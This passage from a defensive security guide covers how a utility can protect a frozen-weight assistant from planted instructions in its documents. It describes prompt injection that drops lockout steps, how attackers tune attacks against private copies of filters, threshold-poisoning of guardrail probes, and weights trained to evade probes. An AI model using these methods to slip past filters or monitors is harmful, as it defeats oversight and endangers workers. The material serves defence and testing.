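Read-only access is the simplest limit. If the assistant's account can search the document store but not write to it, a line planted in one document can still spoil answers that draw on that document, but the assistant can't copy the line into others. With write access, the assistant could spread it to fifty documents before anyone noticed, and the engineers would have to work out which revisions to trust.

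Separate credentials limit what an attacker can reach through an injection. It is safer for the harness to search with the permissions of the engineer who is asking, because the assistant can then never show someone a document they couldn't have opened themselves. If the harness instead uses one account that can open everything, searches always work, but anyone who asks the assistant a question can indirectly read whatever that account can read, including personnel files. If the company adds tools later, each should have its own account with only the permissions it needs. An administrator can then cut off one tool without shutting down the assistant, and can tell from the logs which tool an attacker misused.

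Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo. If the utility lets the assistant prepare work orders, the harness should show an engineer the exact order it will send and hold it until the engineer approves. A summary written by the model would be much less useful, because the planted line that changed the order could also change the summary. Approval requests also have to be fairly rare. An engineer who gets 200 a day will soon approve them without reading, so the company shouldn't require approval for harmless searches.

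None of these limits prevents the assistant from displaying a wrong answer, which is the main risk for the utility. A planted line can remove the lockout step from an answer without anyone exceeding a permission, leaving the engineer who reads the answer as the only check. The harness can make that check easier by linking to the original of each retrieved document below the answer. It has a record of what it retrieved, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to name its sources.

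## Adding defences around weights that cannot be changed

A link to the original document helps only an engineer who opens it. The utility would rather stop a planted line before the model reads it, or catch the altered answer before anyone sees it, and guardrails can sometimes do both. Guardrails are ordinary software, so the company can change them in an afternoon without changing the weights its engineers tested.

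### A filter update in place of a patch

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommended keeping a vulnerable model unchanged and surrounding it with defences, because this scaled better than replacing the model and let engineers release "hot" patches sooner. They had full access to the machine-learning systems they studied, which had millions of users. Engineers were slow to replace a vulnerable model because other software depended on it. Code that processed its outputs was designed for a particular distribution, and systems that relied on stored outputs had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had produced enough data. Known security flaws therefore often went unfixed for a long time.

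That finding comes from experience, without supporting figures. The reasoning still applies well to the utility, because its engineers depend on the old answers just as the other software did.

Suppose an engineer notices on a Monday that an answer left out the lockout step, and finds a planted sentence in a contractor's document. The response would go roughly like this:

1. The team reproduces the failure on the exact snapshot, to confirm that the planted sentence caused it and not a poor search result.
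2. They collect examples. They reword the sentence in fifty or so ways, and also gather honest sentences that look similar, such as one saying that a battery-powered hand tool needs no lockout.
3. They add a rule to the filter, or retrain it on the examples.
4. They test the new filter on these examples, on every attack they have collected before, and on a few thousand ordinary questions and documents.
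5. They install it, keep the previous version in case the new one blocks too much, and run the new filter over everything already in the document store.

The last step is easy to forget, but the same contractor may have planted other lines months ago.

The filter is still only a mitigation, because anyone who can bypass the harness and send text straight to the serving software can manipulate the model as easily as before.

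A filter also adds a new point of failure. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it was never built for. The utility has to decide, for example, what the harness does when the filter crashes. Withholding the answer is safer here, since the engineer can still open the manual.

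### What each kind of guardrail can stop

| Guardrail | What it could stop at the utility | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A known jailbreak in a question, or a planted instruction in a document | New wording, another language, text inside a diagram |
| Output filter | Switching steps that omit the lockout | Any error the filter has no rule for |
| System-prompt change | Some mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as answering when the search found nothing | A planted instruction that overrides the prompt |
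| Rate limit | Someone who tries thousands of inputs on the live system | Someone who experiments on a private copy |
| Narrower use | All attacks on a feature the company removes | Attacks on the features that remain |

An output filter can check what the model produced, whereas an input filter has to predict it from the text going in. If the model's job is narrow enough, the output check can be specific. The utility's most useful guardrail is probably a rule that compares each answer with the procedure it came from. If the procedure has a lockout step and the answer gives a switching sequence without one, the harness holds the answer. The rule works however the attacker worded the planted line. It fails if the attacker deleted the step from the document, and it will sometimes hold a correct answer that phrases the step unusually.

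Rate limits are useful against attackers who need several attempts. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component and the model's parameters. They suggested that a system stop accepting inputs after several bad ones. The utility knows who its users and suppliers are, so it could quarantine all of a contractor's documents after the filter flags two of them.

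The system prompt is the quickest thing to change, so administrators will be tempted to add a sentence after every incident. Each new sentence can also alter answers to unrelated questions, so the engineers should rerun their stored test questions after each change.

Restricting what the model is used for is the most dependable option, but also the least popular. For switching procedures, the assistant could find the right document and display it without a summary. There would then be no summary for a line planted in the document to alter, but the engineers would lose what is probably their favourite feature.

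Every added filter also blocks some legitimate work. If the utility added ten filters that each wrongly blocked 1 percent of questions, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly block almost 10 percent. Engineers blocked that often will start asking a chatbot on their phones instead.

### How well filters detect known attacks

In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues found that methods for rejecting bad inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected. They attributed this partly to a shortage of examples. The standard dataset for detecting fake voice recordings had only 18,000 recordings, while one for transcribing speech had over 65,000.

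Filters for language models have since done much better on paper. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dating from February to December 2023, and tested several ways of telling them apart. Such a filter typically gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary prompts, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two error rates fixed. These results are for filters that wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts:

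| Filter | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters | 13.1% |
| A 3-billion-parameter classifier trained on the first month of data, then left alone | 2.0% |
| The same classifier, retrained every week | 0.2% |
| Active monitoring, which tests whether a suspicious prompt works as a jailbreak | 4.1% of those that produced a harmful answer |

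The comparison puts PromptGuard at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the two 3-billion-parameter classifiers were trained on jailbreaks from the same sources as the test. An operator who buys a general filter and doesn't train it on local examples should expect a result closer to PromptGuard's.

The extra computation is modest. A 3-billion-parameter classifier needs roughly 4 percent as much arithmetic to read a prompt as the utility's 70-billion-parameter model, and its weights take up about 6 gigabytes. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than the electricity used. If engineers ask 1,000 legitimate questions a day, a 1 percent false-alarm rate blocks ten of them and a 0.1 percent rate blocks one. Piet and colleagues concentrate on very low rates because ordinary prompts greatly outnumber attacks.

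The utility can't assume that its own filter would miss only 0.2 percent of attacks. The jailbreaks in the dataset are general-purpose wrappers, which an attacker can combine with any harmful request. About 3,000 of them are samples from 76 wrappers on a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. These wrappers tend to be long passages that tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules. A sentence in a maintenance document saying that crews may skip the lockout looks nothing like them, so the utility would have to train and test its filter on its own examples of planted sentences.

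### Filters also go out of date

To see how a filter performs when nobody updates it, Piet and colleagues then trained the classifier on one month of labelled prompts and followed it for nine more months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent because people had moved on to other jailbreaks.

Weekly retraining almost eliminated the decline, and it needed no new human labels. Each week, the current classifier labelled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or ordinary prompts. The researchers treated those labels as correct, added the labelled prompts to the training data, and trained the following week's classifier. This can work because jailbreaks change gradually. The current classifier still correctly labels a slightly altered version of last week's jailbreak, and the next classifier learns from it.

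With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts, the classifier that was not retrained missed 4.2 percent of jailbreaks over the period, while the retrained one missed 0.3 percent. Retraining with perfectly accurate human labels gave the same 0.3 percent. In the final month, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining.

The method helps less when there is little starting data. With only one week of initial human labels and monthly retraining, the classifier missed 4.4 percent of jailbreaks at a 0.3 percent false-alarm rate, barely better than the 4.5 percent it missed with no retraining. The researchers also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it missed 2.2 percent of jailbreaks, slightly more than with no retraining.

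The dataset's timeline is partly simulated. The researchers had no record of which jailbreaks people used on a given day, so they inferred this from archived vote counts, assuming that novices pick popular jailbreaks and experienced users pick ones that are gaining votes. The general pattern is believable, but the exact rate of decline in 2023 is a poor guide to today's rate.

Unlike a chatbot company, the utility might not see a single attack all year. The dataset contains roughly one jailbreak for every five ordinary prompts, which gives a self-labelling filter plenty to learn from. The utility's filter would have only ordinary prompts to learn from, so the utility has to get new attack examples from published research, a supplier or other utilities.

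### Attacks of a new kind

Self-labelling breaks down when an attack looks unlike anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly-retrained classifier on two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that do not appear in the dataset. Many of these prompts worked on the target, a 7-billion-parameter model called Mistral. The table shows how many of the successful ones each detector caught:

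| Attack | Prompts that produced a harmful answer | Caught by the classifier | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 74% | 14% | 79% |

A classifier that missed 0.2 percent of familiar jailbreaks therefore missed 86 to 90 percent of these.

Active monitoring did better because it tests what a prompt does. It starts only when a moderation tool has flagged the model's answer as harmful. A second language model then separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request inside it. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests, sends them to a small model, and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. If it finds at least five, it reports a jailbreak. Its accuracy stayed constant across the ten months.

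The test is a poor substitute for a filter, since it begins only after the model has produced the harmful answer. It also misses failed attempts, and it detected only 81.5 percent of all jailbreaks in the dataset. It could still be a useful source of examples for the next filter update, which is how Piet and colleagues suggest analysts use it.

### The same attack against the filter and the model

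These results help to show how much a filter protects the utility. In the earlier example, each planted line had a 0.1 percent chance of success, so a contractor who made 5,000 attempts on a private copy was almost certain to find one that worked. If a filter stops 95 percent of the lines that would otherwise succeed, the chance per attempt falls to 0.005 percent, and the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.99995^5,000, or about 22 percent.

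| Share of working attacks the filter stops | Chance per attempt | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 50,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.1% | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 12%, as with an unfamiliar kind of attack | 0.088% | 35.6% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.005% | 2.5% | 22.1% | 91.8% |
| 99.7% | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 13.9% |

How to interpret the 22 percent depends on whether the contractor has a copy of the filter. If the utility uses a filter that anyone can download, the contractor can run it at home with the model, discard every line it catches, and deliver one document that passes both. With 50,000 attempts, this would probably succeed.

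If the filter is private, the contractor can test lines only against the model. About five of the 5,000 will work on the model, and the contractor has to submit those five to the real system to learn whether the filter stops them. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 22 percent, but the filter will probably catch several others first, and the utility will know who sent them. The company therefore has good reason to train its own filter and restrict who can copy it, even if a public one scores slightly better.

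The calculation also assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, so that the filter stops 95 percent of the attacks that work on the model. A filter's advertised rate usually covers attacks in general, and an attack that works on the model may also get past the filter, especially if the filter is itself a small language model. If the filter stopped 95 percent of all attacks but only half of those that work on the model, each attempt would have a 0.05 percent chance of success, and the contractor would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts.

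In the AutoDAN and GCG results, which come from hundreds of successful prompts, the same attacks defeated both the model and the classifier most of the time. One result in Piet and colleagues' data seems to conflict with this. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained classifier missed, 57 percent produced a harmful answer, whereas the detection rates imply that about 85 percent of all the jailbreaks did, so the missed ones look weaker than average. But at a 0.2 percent miss rate, the classifier missed only about seven jailbreaks, and four out of seven is 57 percent.

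Even those attacks did not adapt to the filter. Piet and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. Evtimov and colleagues note that between 2017 and 2020, attackers who knew how defences for image models worked repeatedly defeated ones that had scored well in tests. The published miss rates are therefore best read as rates for attackers who aren't trying to evade the filter. To get a figure for its own calculation, the utility would have to give a tester full access to the filter and the model and count how many attacks get through both.

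### A fixed threshold over a different model

Some filters, called probes, use the model's internal calculations instead of the text. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses these to score how harmful the prompt looks. Running it takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the hidden states.

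A probe suits frozen weights because the hidden states it was built for stay the same. It can fail badly if someone changes the weights and keeps the old probe. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version and set its threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then switched to the new version without changing the probe or threshold.

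They counted a probe as failing closed if its false-alarm rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell to half or less. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 comparisons:

| Group | Comparisons | Failed closed | Failed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a raw model replaced by its chat version | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly one chat version replaced by another, or a later stage of its training | 9 | 2 | 1 |

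The second group is closer to an ordinary upgrade, so its three failures in nine are probably the better guide for an operator. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for each group, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 percent to 15.12 percent. At 1,000 questions a day, the utility would go from wrongly blocking about ten questions to wrongly blocking about 151, and somebody would soon complain. The one probe that failed open would be harder to notice. It caught 36.5 percent of harmful prompts, down from 73.8 percent, but its false alarms almost disappeared, so its users would think the filter had improved.

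AUROC, a common test of a classifier, would not have revealed either failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the worst case, it was 0.917 before the update and 0.911 after. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but about 15 percent of harmless prompts now exceed the same threshold.

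The check that revealed the failures uses the threshold directly. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set it, runs them through the new model, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. With T as the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ as the old mean and standard deviation, μ₁ and σ₁ as the new ones, and Z as a value drawn from a standard bell curve:

estimated change in false alarms = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

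In the example above, this gives about 15. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, it caught 91.8 percent of the damaged probes and correctly cleared 89.8 percent of the undamaged ones. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9 percent of the damaged probes. Counting how many of the stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, so the utility could use that count instead.

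The repair also takes little effort. Shire and Kim recalculated the threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate returned to within about 2 percent of its target, though the detection rate did not always return to its old level.

The stored prompts then become a target for attackers. The threshold is set so that 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts score above it, so an attacker who inserts 10 harmful prompts with very high scores can fill all 10 places and push the threshold above every harmless prompt. With the threshold raised this way, the probe caught between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of harmful prompts in the tests. The utility should hash the stored prompts and restrict who can edit them, as it does with the weights.

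An attacker who supplies the new weights can also try to train them to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. Shire and Kim tested this attack on three categories. For one of them, it worked in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC rule or the false-alarm check. Checking with a small private set of labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the attack, but they designed this check after seeing the attack, and no attacker had tried to evade the check.

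The utility avoids most of this as long as it doesn't change its weights. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics card, the false-alarm rate differed by less than 0.3 percent of its value, so replacing a server shouldn't make a probe much less accurate. A new system prompt might, because it also changes the hidden states. The utility can check this quickly with the stored prompts.

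### Changing the weights once

The utility could also change the weights once, test the result, and freeze them again. The obvious way is to fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of planted instructions and the answers it should have given. Another is to edit the model, altering a few weights to change a particular behaviour. Mithril Security planted its falsehood this way, and in principle the same technique could remove one. But an edit that fixes the answer to one phrasing of a question may not fix the answer to others.

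Either method could reduce the weakness itself, including for attackers who get around the filters, but it could also damage something else. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards even though the users had no harmful intent. It argues that without a guarantee made in advance, the whole updated model has to be evaluated again before it can be used in a safety-critical setting. For the utility, that means new hashes, a new set of stored answers, and rerunning all 400 test questions, the valve checks and every attack in its collection.

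The filters also need retesting. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters and left the probes unchanged. After only 25 training steps on safety examples, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was about 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for an adapter trained on general instructions. They trained each adapter only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a repair meant to make the model safer could easily make a probe unusable.

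Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of this retesting. Their method gives every weight a range around its current value. It looks for the widest ranges within which it can prove that every combination of weights keeps performance on the old task at or above a chosen minimum. The developer can then train the model in any way, and the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge. The proof takes fairly little computation, at most about four times that of running the model normally on the same inputs.

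The proof guarantees only a minimum average performance. If the utility required 97 percent accuracy on its 400 questions, an updated model could be approved and still get 12 of them wrong, including one about the valve. The guarantee also covers only how well the model keeps its existing abilities. An update that changes nothing would satisfy it, so the utility would still have to test whether the new weights resist the attack.

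Keeping a network's old behaviour can limit how much it can learn. In one experiment, a small network had to learn new handwritten digits without forgetting the earlier ones. It reached 20 percent accuracy on the new digits with the basic method. When the researchers used some examples of the new digits to decide which weights to leave free to change, accuracy rose to 73 percent but varied widely between runs.

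The method has also not been shown to work on a whole language model, let alone one with 70 billion parameters. The larger experiments updated only a final layer, for example to classify hate speech from the fixed outputs of a commercial model. The proofs become looser as a network gets deeper, until the early layers can hardly change.

For now, the utility would do better to keep updating its filters than to change the weights. If planted instructions kept getting past the filters in new wording, fine-tuning might be worth trying. But it would require nearly as much testing as adopting a newer model, and the utility would still have a model from 2024.

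## Monitoring and re-testing a model that does not change

The utility last tested its assistant on 2 June 2026. By October the weights are still the same, but contractors have added several hundred documents, an administrator has patched the serving software, and researchers have published new attacks and better methods of eliciting old models' capabilities. The utility needs to repeat the tests, but first it has to confirm that the model is the same one it tested in June.

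### Checking that the model is still the same

The utility can do this in a few minutes by hashing the model's files and comparing its answers with stored ones. A company that uses a provider's model can check only the name, which may be an alias that the provider can point to a different model. For example, the name deepseek-chat has worked without interruption since May 2024, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A customer that tested deepseek-chat in 2024 would have results for a model it stopped using long ago, even if it never changed its own code.

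A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. Many snapshots have a date in their name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. But starting with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic uses names without dates for fixed snapshots, while its convenience aliases move to newer versions. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, documents that it automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A customer therefore has to read the provider's policy for each name it uses.

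The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service puts a content filter around OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own interface doesn't have that filter. Together AI runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. A company that switches hosts should test the model again even if its name stays the same.

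### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. An undisclosed switch to a stricter safety filter counts, even if the weights stay the same. To assess whether outsiders could notice such changes, they scored nine providers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between chatbots and programming interfaces, deprecation, the traceability of safety tests, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They also scored seven hosting companies on four further questions.

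The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere got 22, a slightly higher share of the points available to it than OpenAI's, because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes a change log | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
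| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, partially |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety tests | 0 |

Change logs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine providers (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing versions behave.

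Even a long safety document may not link test results to the exact model version customers use. OpenAI's 40-page document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated snapshots, and the document doesn't specify which snapshot produced each result. Anthropic came closest to providing this link, stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions.

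The study relied on public documents and ordinary access to the interfaces. One author scored the providers, and the other then checked the evidence. A low score means that a provider discloses little, not that it secretly changes its models, and the study couldn't measure how often a pinned snapshot changes. Customers therefore have no public way to check a provider's promise that a dated name will keep referring to the same model. Replicate, another hosting company, comes closer to offering one by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents, but customers who never see the files still have to trust that Replicate runs the ones that match the hash.

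Customers may also need permission to test a model. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. These clauses are unlikely to be aimed at a company checking its own assistant, but the company should ask the provider before sending it thousands of attack prompts.

### Testing a hosted model on a schedule

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 50 defences for models that companies use as a service. Only one, model equality testing, lets a customer check the served model without the provider's help. The customer collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, some from the service and some from a trusted copy of the weights. A statistical test then estimates whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the method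 detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy of it, so the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change after the first sample, but not whether the provider was originally serving the right model. The customer should therefore collect the first sample on the day it approves the model, when its other test results are also recent.

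A reasonable routine is to send the same 50 prompts every week, ten times each, with the same settings. The prompts should include ordinary questions, some that the model should refuse, and a few for which it is only slightly more likely to give one answer than another, because small changes are likely to show up in those first. Turning off random sampling or fixing the random seed reduces the variation between answers, but the provider can still change the model.

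If each weekly test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a change, the customer should expect two or three false alarms a year. A threshold of 1 percent would reduce that to about one every two years, but the test would miss more small changes. Repeating the test the next day takes little effort and will rule out most false alarms. If the difference persists, the customer knows that something changed, but it can't tell from the answers alone whether the provider altered the weights, a filter or the serving software. It has to ask the provider, and repeat its own safety tests in the meantime.

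### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or a new evaluation: a marked shift in what a system can do or refuses to do, a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and a change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter, the search system or a tool. They designed these as duties for providers and offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. But an operator can apply the same idea to its own system, where it knows about most component changes in advance.

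The utility's plan might look like this:

| Date or trigger | What the company tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 100 recent questions from real users, which an engineer grades | End of the month |
| Every six months | All 400 stored questions, every attack in the collection, and 300 new planted lines | Next due 2 December 2026 |
| Every year | An attack by an outside tester with full access to the model, harness and filters | June 2027 |
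| A new class of attack | At least 300 examples of the new attack | Two weeks after publication |
| A new tool | Everything the tool can do if the model follows a planted instruction | Before anyone uses it |
| A new data source | Planted lines in that source, and questions that need its documents | Before the assistant can search it |
| A new version of the serving software | The 50 stored answers, then the 400 questions if any differ noticeably | Before it goes live |
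| Twice as many users as at the last full test | Recent questions from the new users, and a review of permissions | One month |

The last trigger is easy to overlook because nothing technical changes. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions. At 1,000 questions a day, that happens about every 100 days, and at 2,000 a day, about every 50. New users are also likely to ask about equipment that the original testers didn't think of.

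A new attack matters only if it could reach the assistant. The utility's model accepts only text, so testing a jailbreak that hides text in images can wait. Whoever skips a test should record the reason, because a later change to the harness could make that reason invalid.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the utility puts 300 different malicious lines into test documents, and the assistant follows none of them. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. An attacker with a 1 percent success rate would still succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts.

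For a test with no successful attacks, a handy approximation of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials, with no successful attack | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

One success in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0 percent to about 1.6 percent. Small differences between rounds of testing are weak evidence that anything has changed. If three of 300 attacks worked in June and nine of 300 worked in December, the measured rate would have tripled, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The company should read the nine answers and run more trials before it concludes that the assistant has become easier to attack.

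These limits assume independent trials, but rewordings of a single trick are not independent, whether a tester or an attacker sends them. Sending the same line 300 times would also reveal little more than sending it once, because the utility's serving software always picks the most likely text.

The result also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search and human testers. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent against most of them, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. The utility's plan therefore includes a yearly test by someone who knows how its filters work.

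### Keeping the judge and the number of attempts the same

An attack success rate also depends on who or what judges success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

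| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping it in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Rewriting it with persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the model judge. In a sample of 50 answers that one of the models gave to this attack, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted those as successes because they contained no refusal. If the utility had used keyword matching in June and a model judge in December, its reported success rate for this attack could have fallen from 96 to 3 percent without any change in the assistant. No simple conversion between judges would fix this, because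 the classifier counted far more successes than the model judge on one attack and far fewer on another.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. On Vicuna, one of the three models, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the layered-fiction method. The fiction method's success rate rose to 66 percent when it was given five attempts instead of one, and the rewriting method's fell to 16 percent when it was cut from five parallel searches to one.

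Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the original 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the three judging methods found a success. With 100 answers per request and ordinary random sampling, the model judge found at least one success for 50 percent of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42 percent. Keyword matching gave 100 percent, partly because some answers were incoherent.

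More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and the test keeps the worst of 100 answers to each request, the test will report a success for about 63 percent of requests even if every answer is harmless.

The study covered only three small models, did not repeat the full experiment, and did not check the model judge against independent labels. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also helped run some of the attacks it judged. The gap of 93 percentage points is far too large for these problems to explain, but the smaller differences are less reliable.

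The utility should therefore freeze its judge along with its model. If the judge is a language model, the utility can store its weights, instructions and scoring threshold with the test results. A judge behind a provider's interface may change or disappear. If the utility also saves every answer, it can replace the judge later, because it can score the old answers with both judges and see how much of any difference comes from the switch. A simple rule may be enough for planted lines about lockouts, since an engineer can define which step the answer must contain.

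### What developers promise to repeat

Some developers retest released models, mainly for the ability to help with large cyberattacks or weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. It also says that risk assessment "may" continue after deployment, which leaves the timing largely to OpenAI. Operators could more usefully copy OpenAI's commitment to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The utility's June report could state, for example, that its conclusions lapse if the assistant gets write access or if outside contractors can add documents without review.

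Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed at the time. Older models are therefore included for as long as customers can use them. But a report can draw on earlier test results, so these models may not be re-tested for each one.

Such commitments are not the norm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. Seven scored 10 percent or less for committing to a regular testing schedule. Anthropic scored 100 percent, but version 3.0 of its policy has since replaced the version that was scored. Naver promised new tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Microsoft promised to evaluate models again at least every six months, specifically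 to account for better tools and further training.

Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 percent or less for tracking outside changes, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to draw more capability from a model. For a frozen model, those changes are the main reason to repeat a capability test. The scores measure what companies have written down, so some may do more than they promise and others less.

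None of this replaces the utility's own tests. A developer that re-tests its 2024 model for help with weapons will not learn whether the utility's assistant leaves out a lockout step, because the developer does not have the utility's documents or harness.

### Drift and the lesson from medicine

Hospitals used fixed predictive models long before chat assistants came into use, and drift is easier to see in medicine because the outcome eventually becomes known. Suppose a hospital installs a model that estimates each patient's risk of a serious infection. In the first year, it estimates a 20 percent risk for 1,000 patients, and 200 of them become infected. The hospital then improves its hygiene, and only 100 in 1,000 similar patients become infected, but the model still estimates their risk at 20 percent.

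AUROC would fail to detect this, as it did with the filter probes, because the model may still rank patients correctly. But if doctors start treatment at an estimated risk of 15 percent, they will now treat many patients whose real risk is about 10 percent. The hospital could correct this without changing the weights by converting each estimate of 20 percent to 10 percent.

Other changes are harder to correct. A new records system might report a blood test in different units, which would suddenly make the model's predictions badly wrong. A correct warning will also look like a false alarm in the records if it leads doctors to treat the patient early and the infection never develops. The hospital therefore has to track what staff did after each warning, as well as what happened to the patient.

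The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. Locking prevents unexpected changes in the model, but it doesn't prevent the patients from changing. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what results they must achieve. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

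The utility could write a similar plan for the parts around its weights. For example, its managers could authorize the security team in advance to install any new filter that blocks at most 0.5 percent of ordinary questions and catches every attack in the collection. Any other change would need the managers' approval.

The utility also needs fresh questions to detect drift. The 400 stored questions help reveal changes in the system, but they reflect the equipment and the engineers' concerns when they were written. The assistant could answer 388 of them correctly every six months while getting worse at the questions people now ask. If an engineer grades 100 recent questions and the assistant gets only 85 right, the stored questions probably no longer represent the work.

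### Knowledge that stops in 2024

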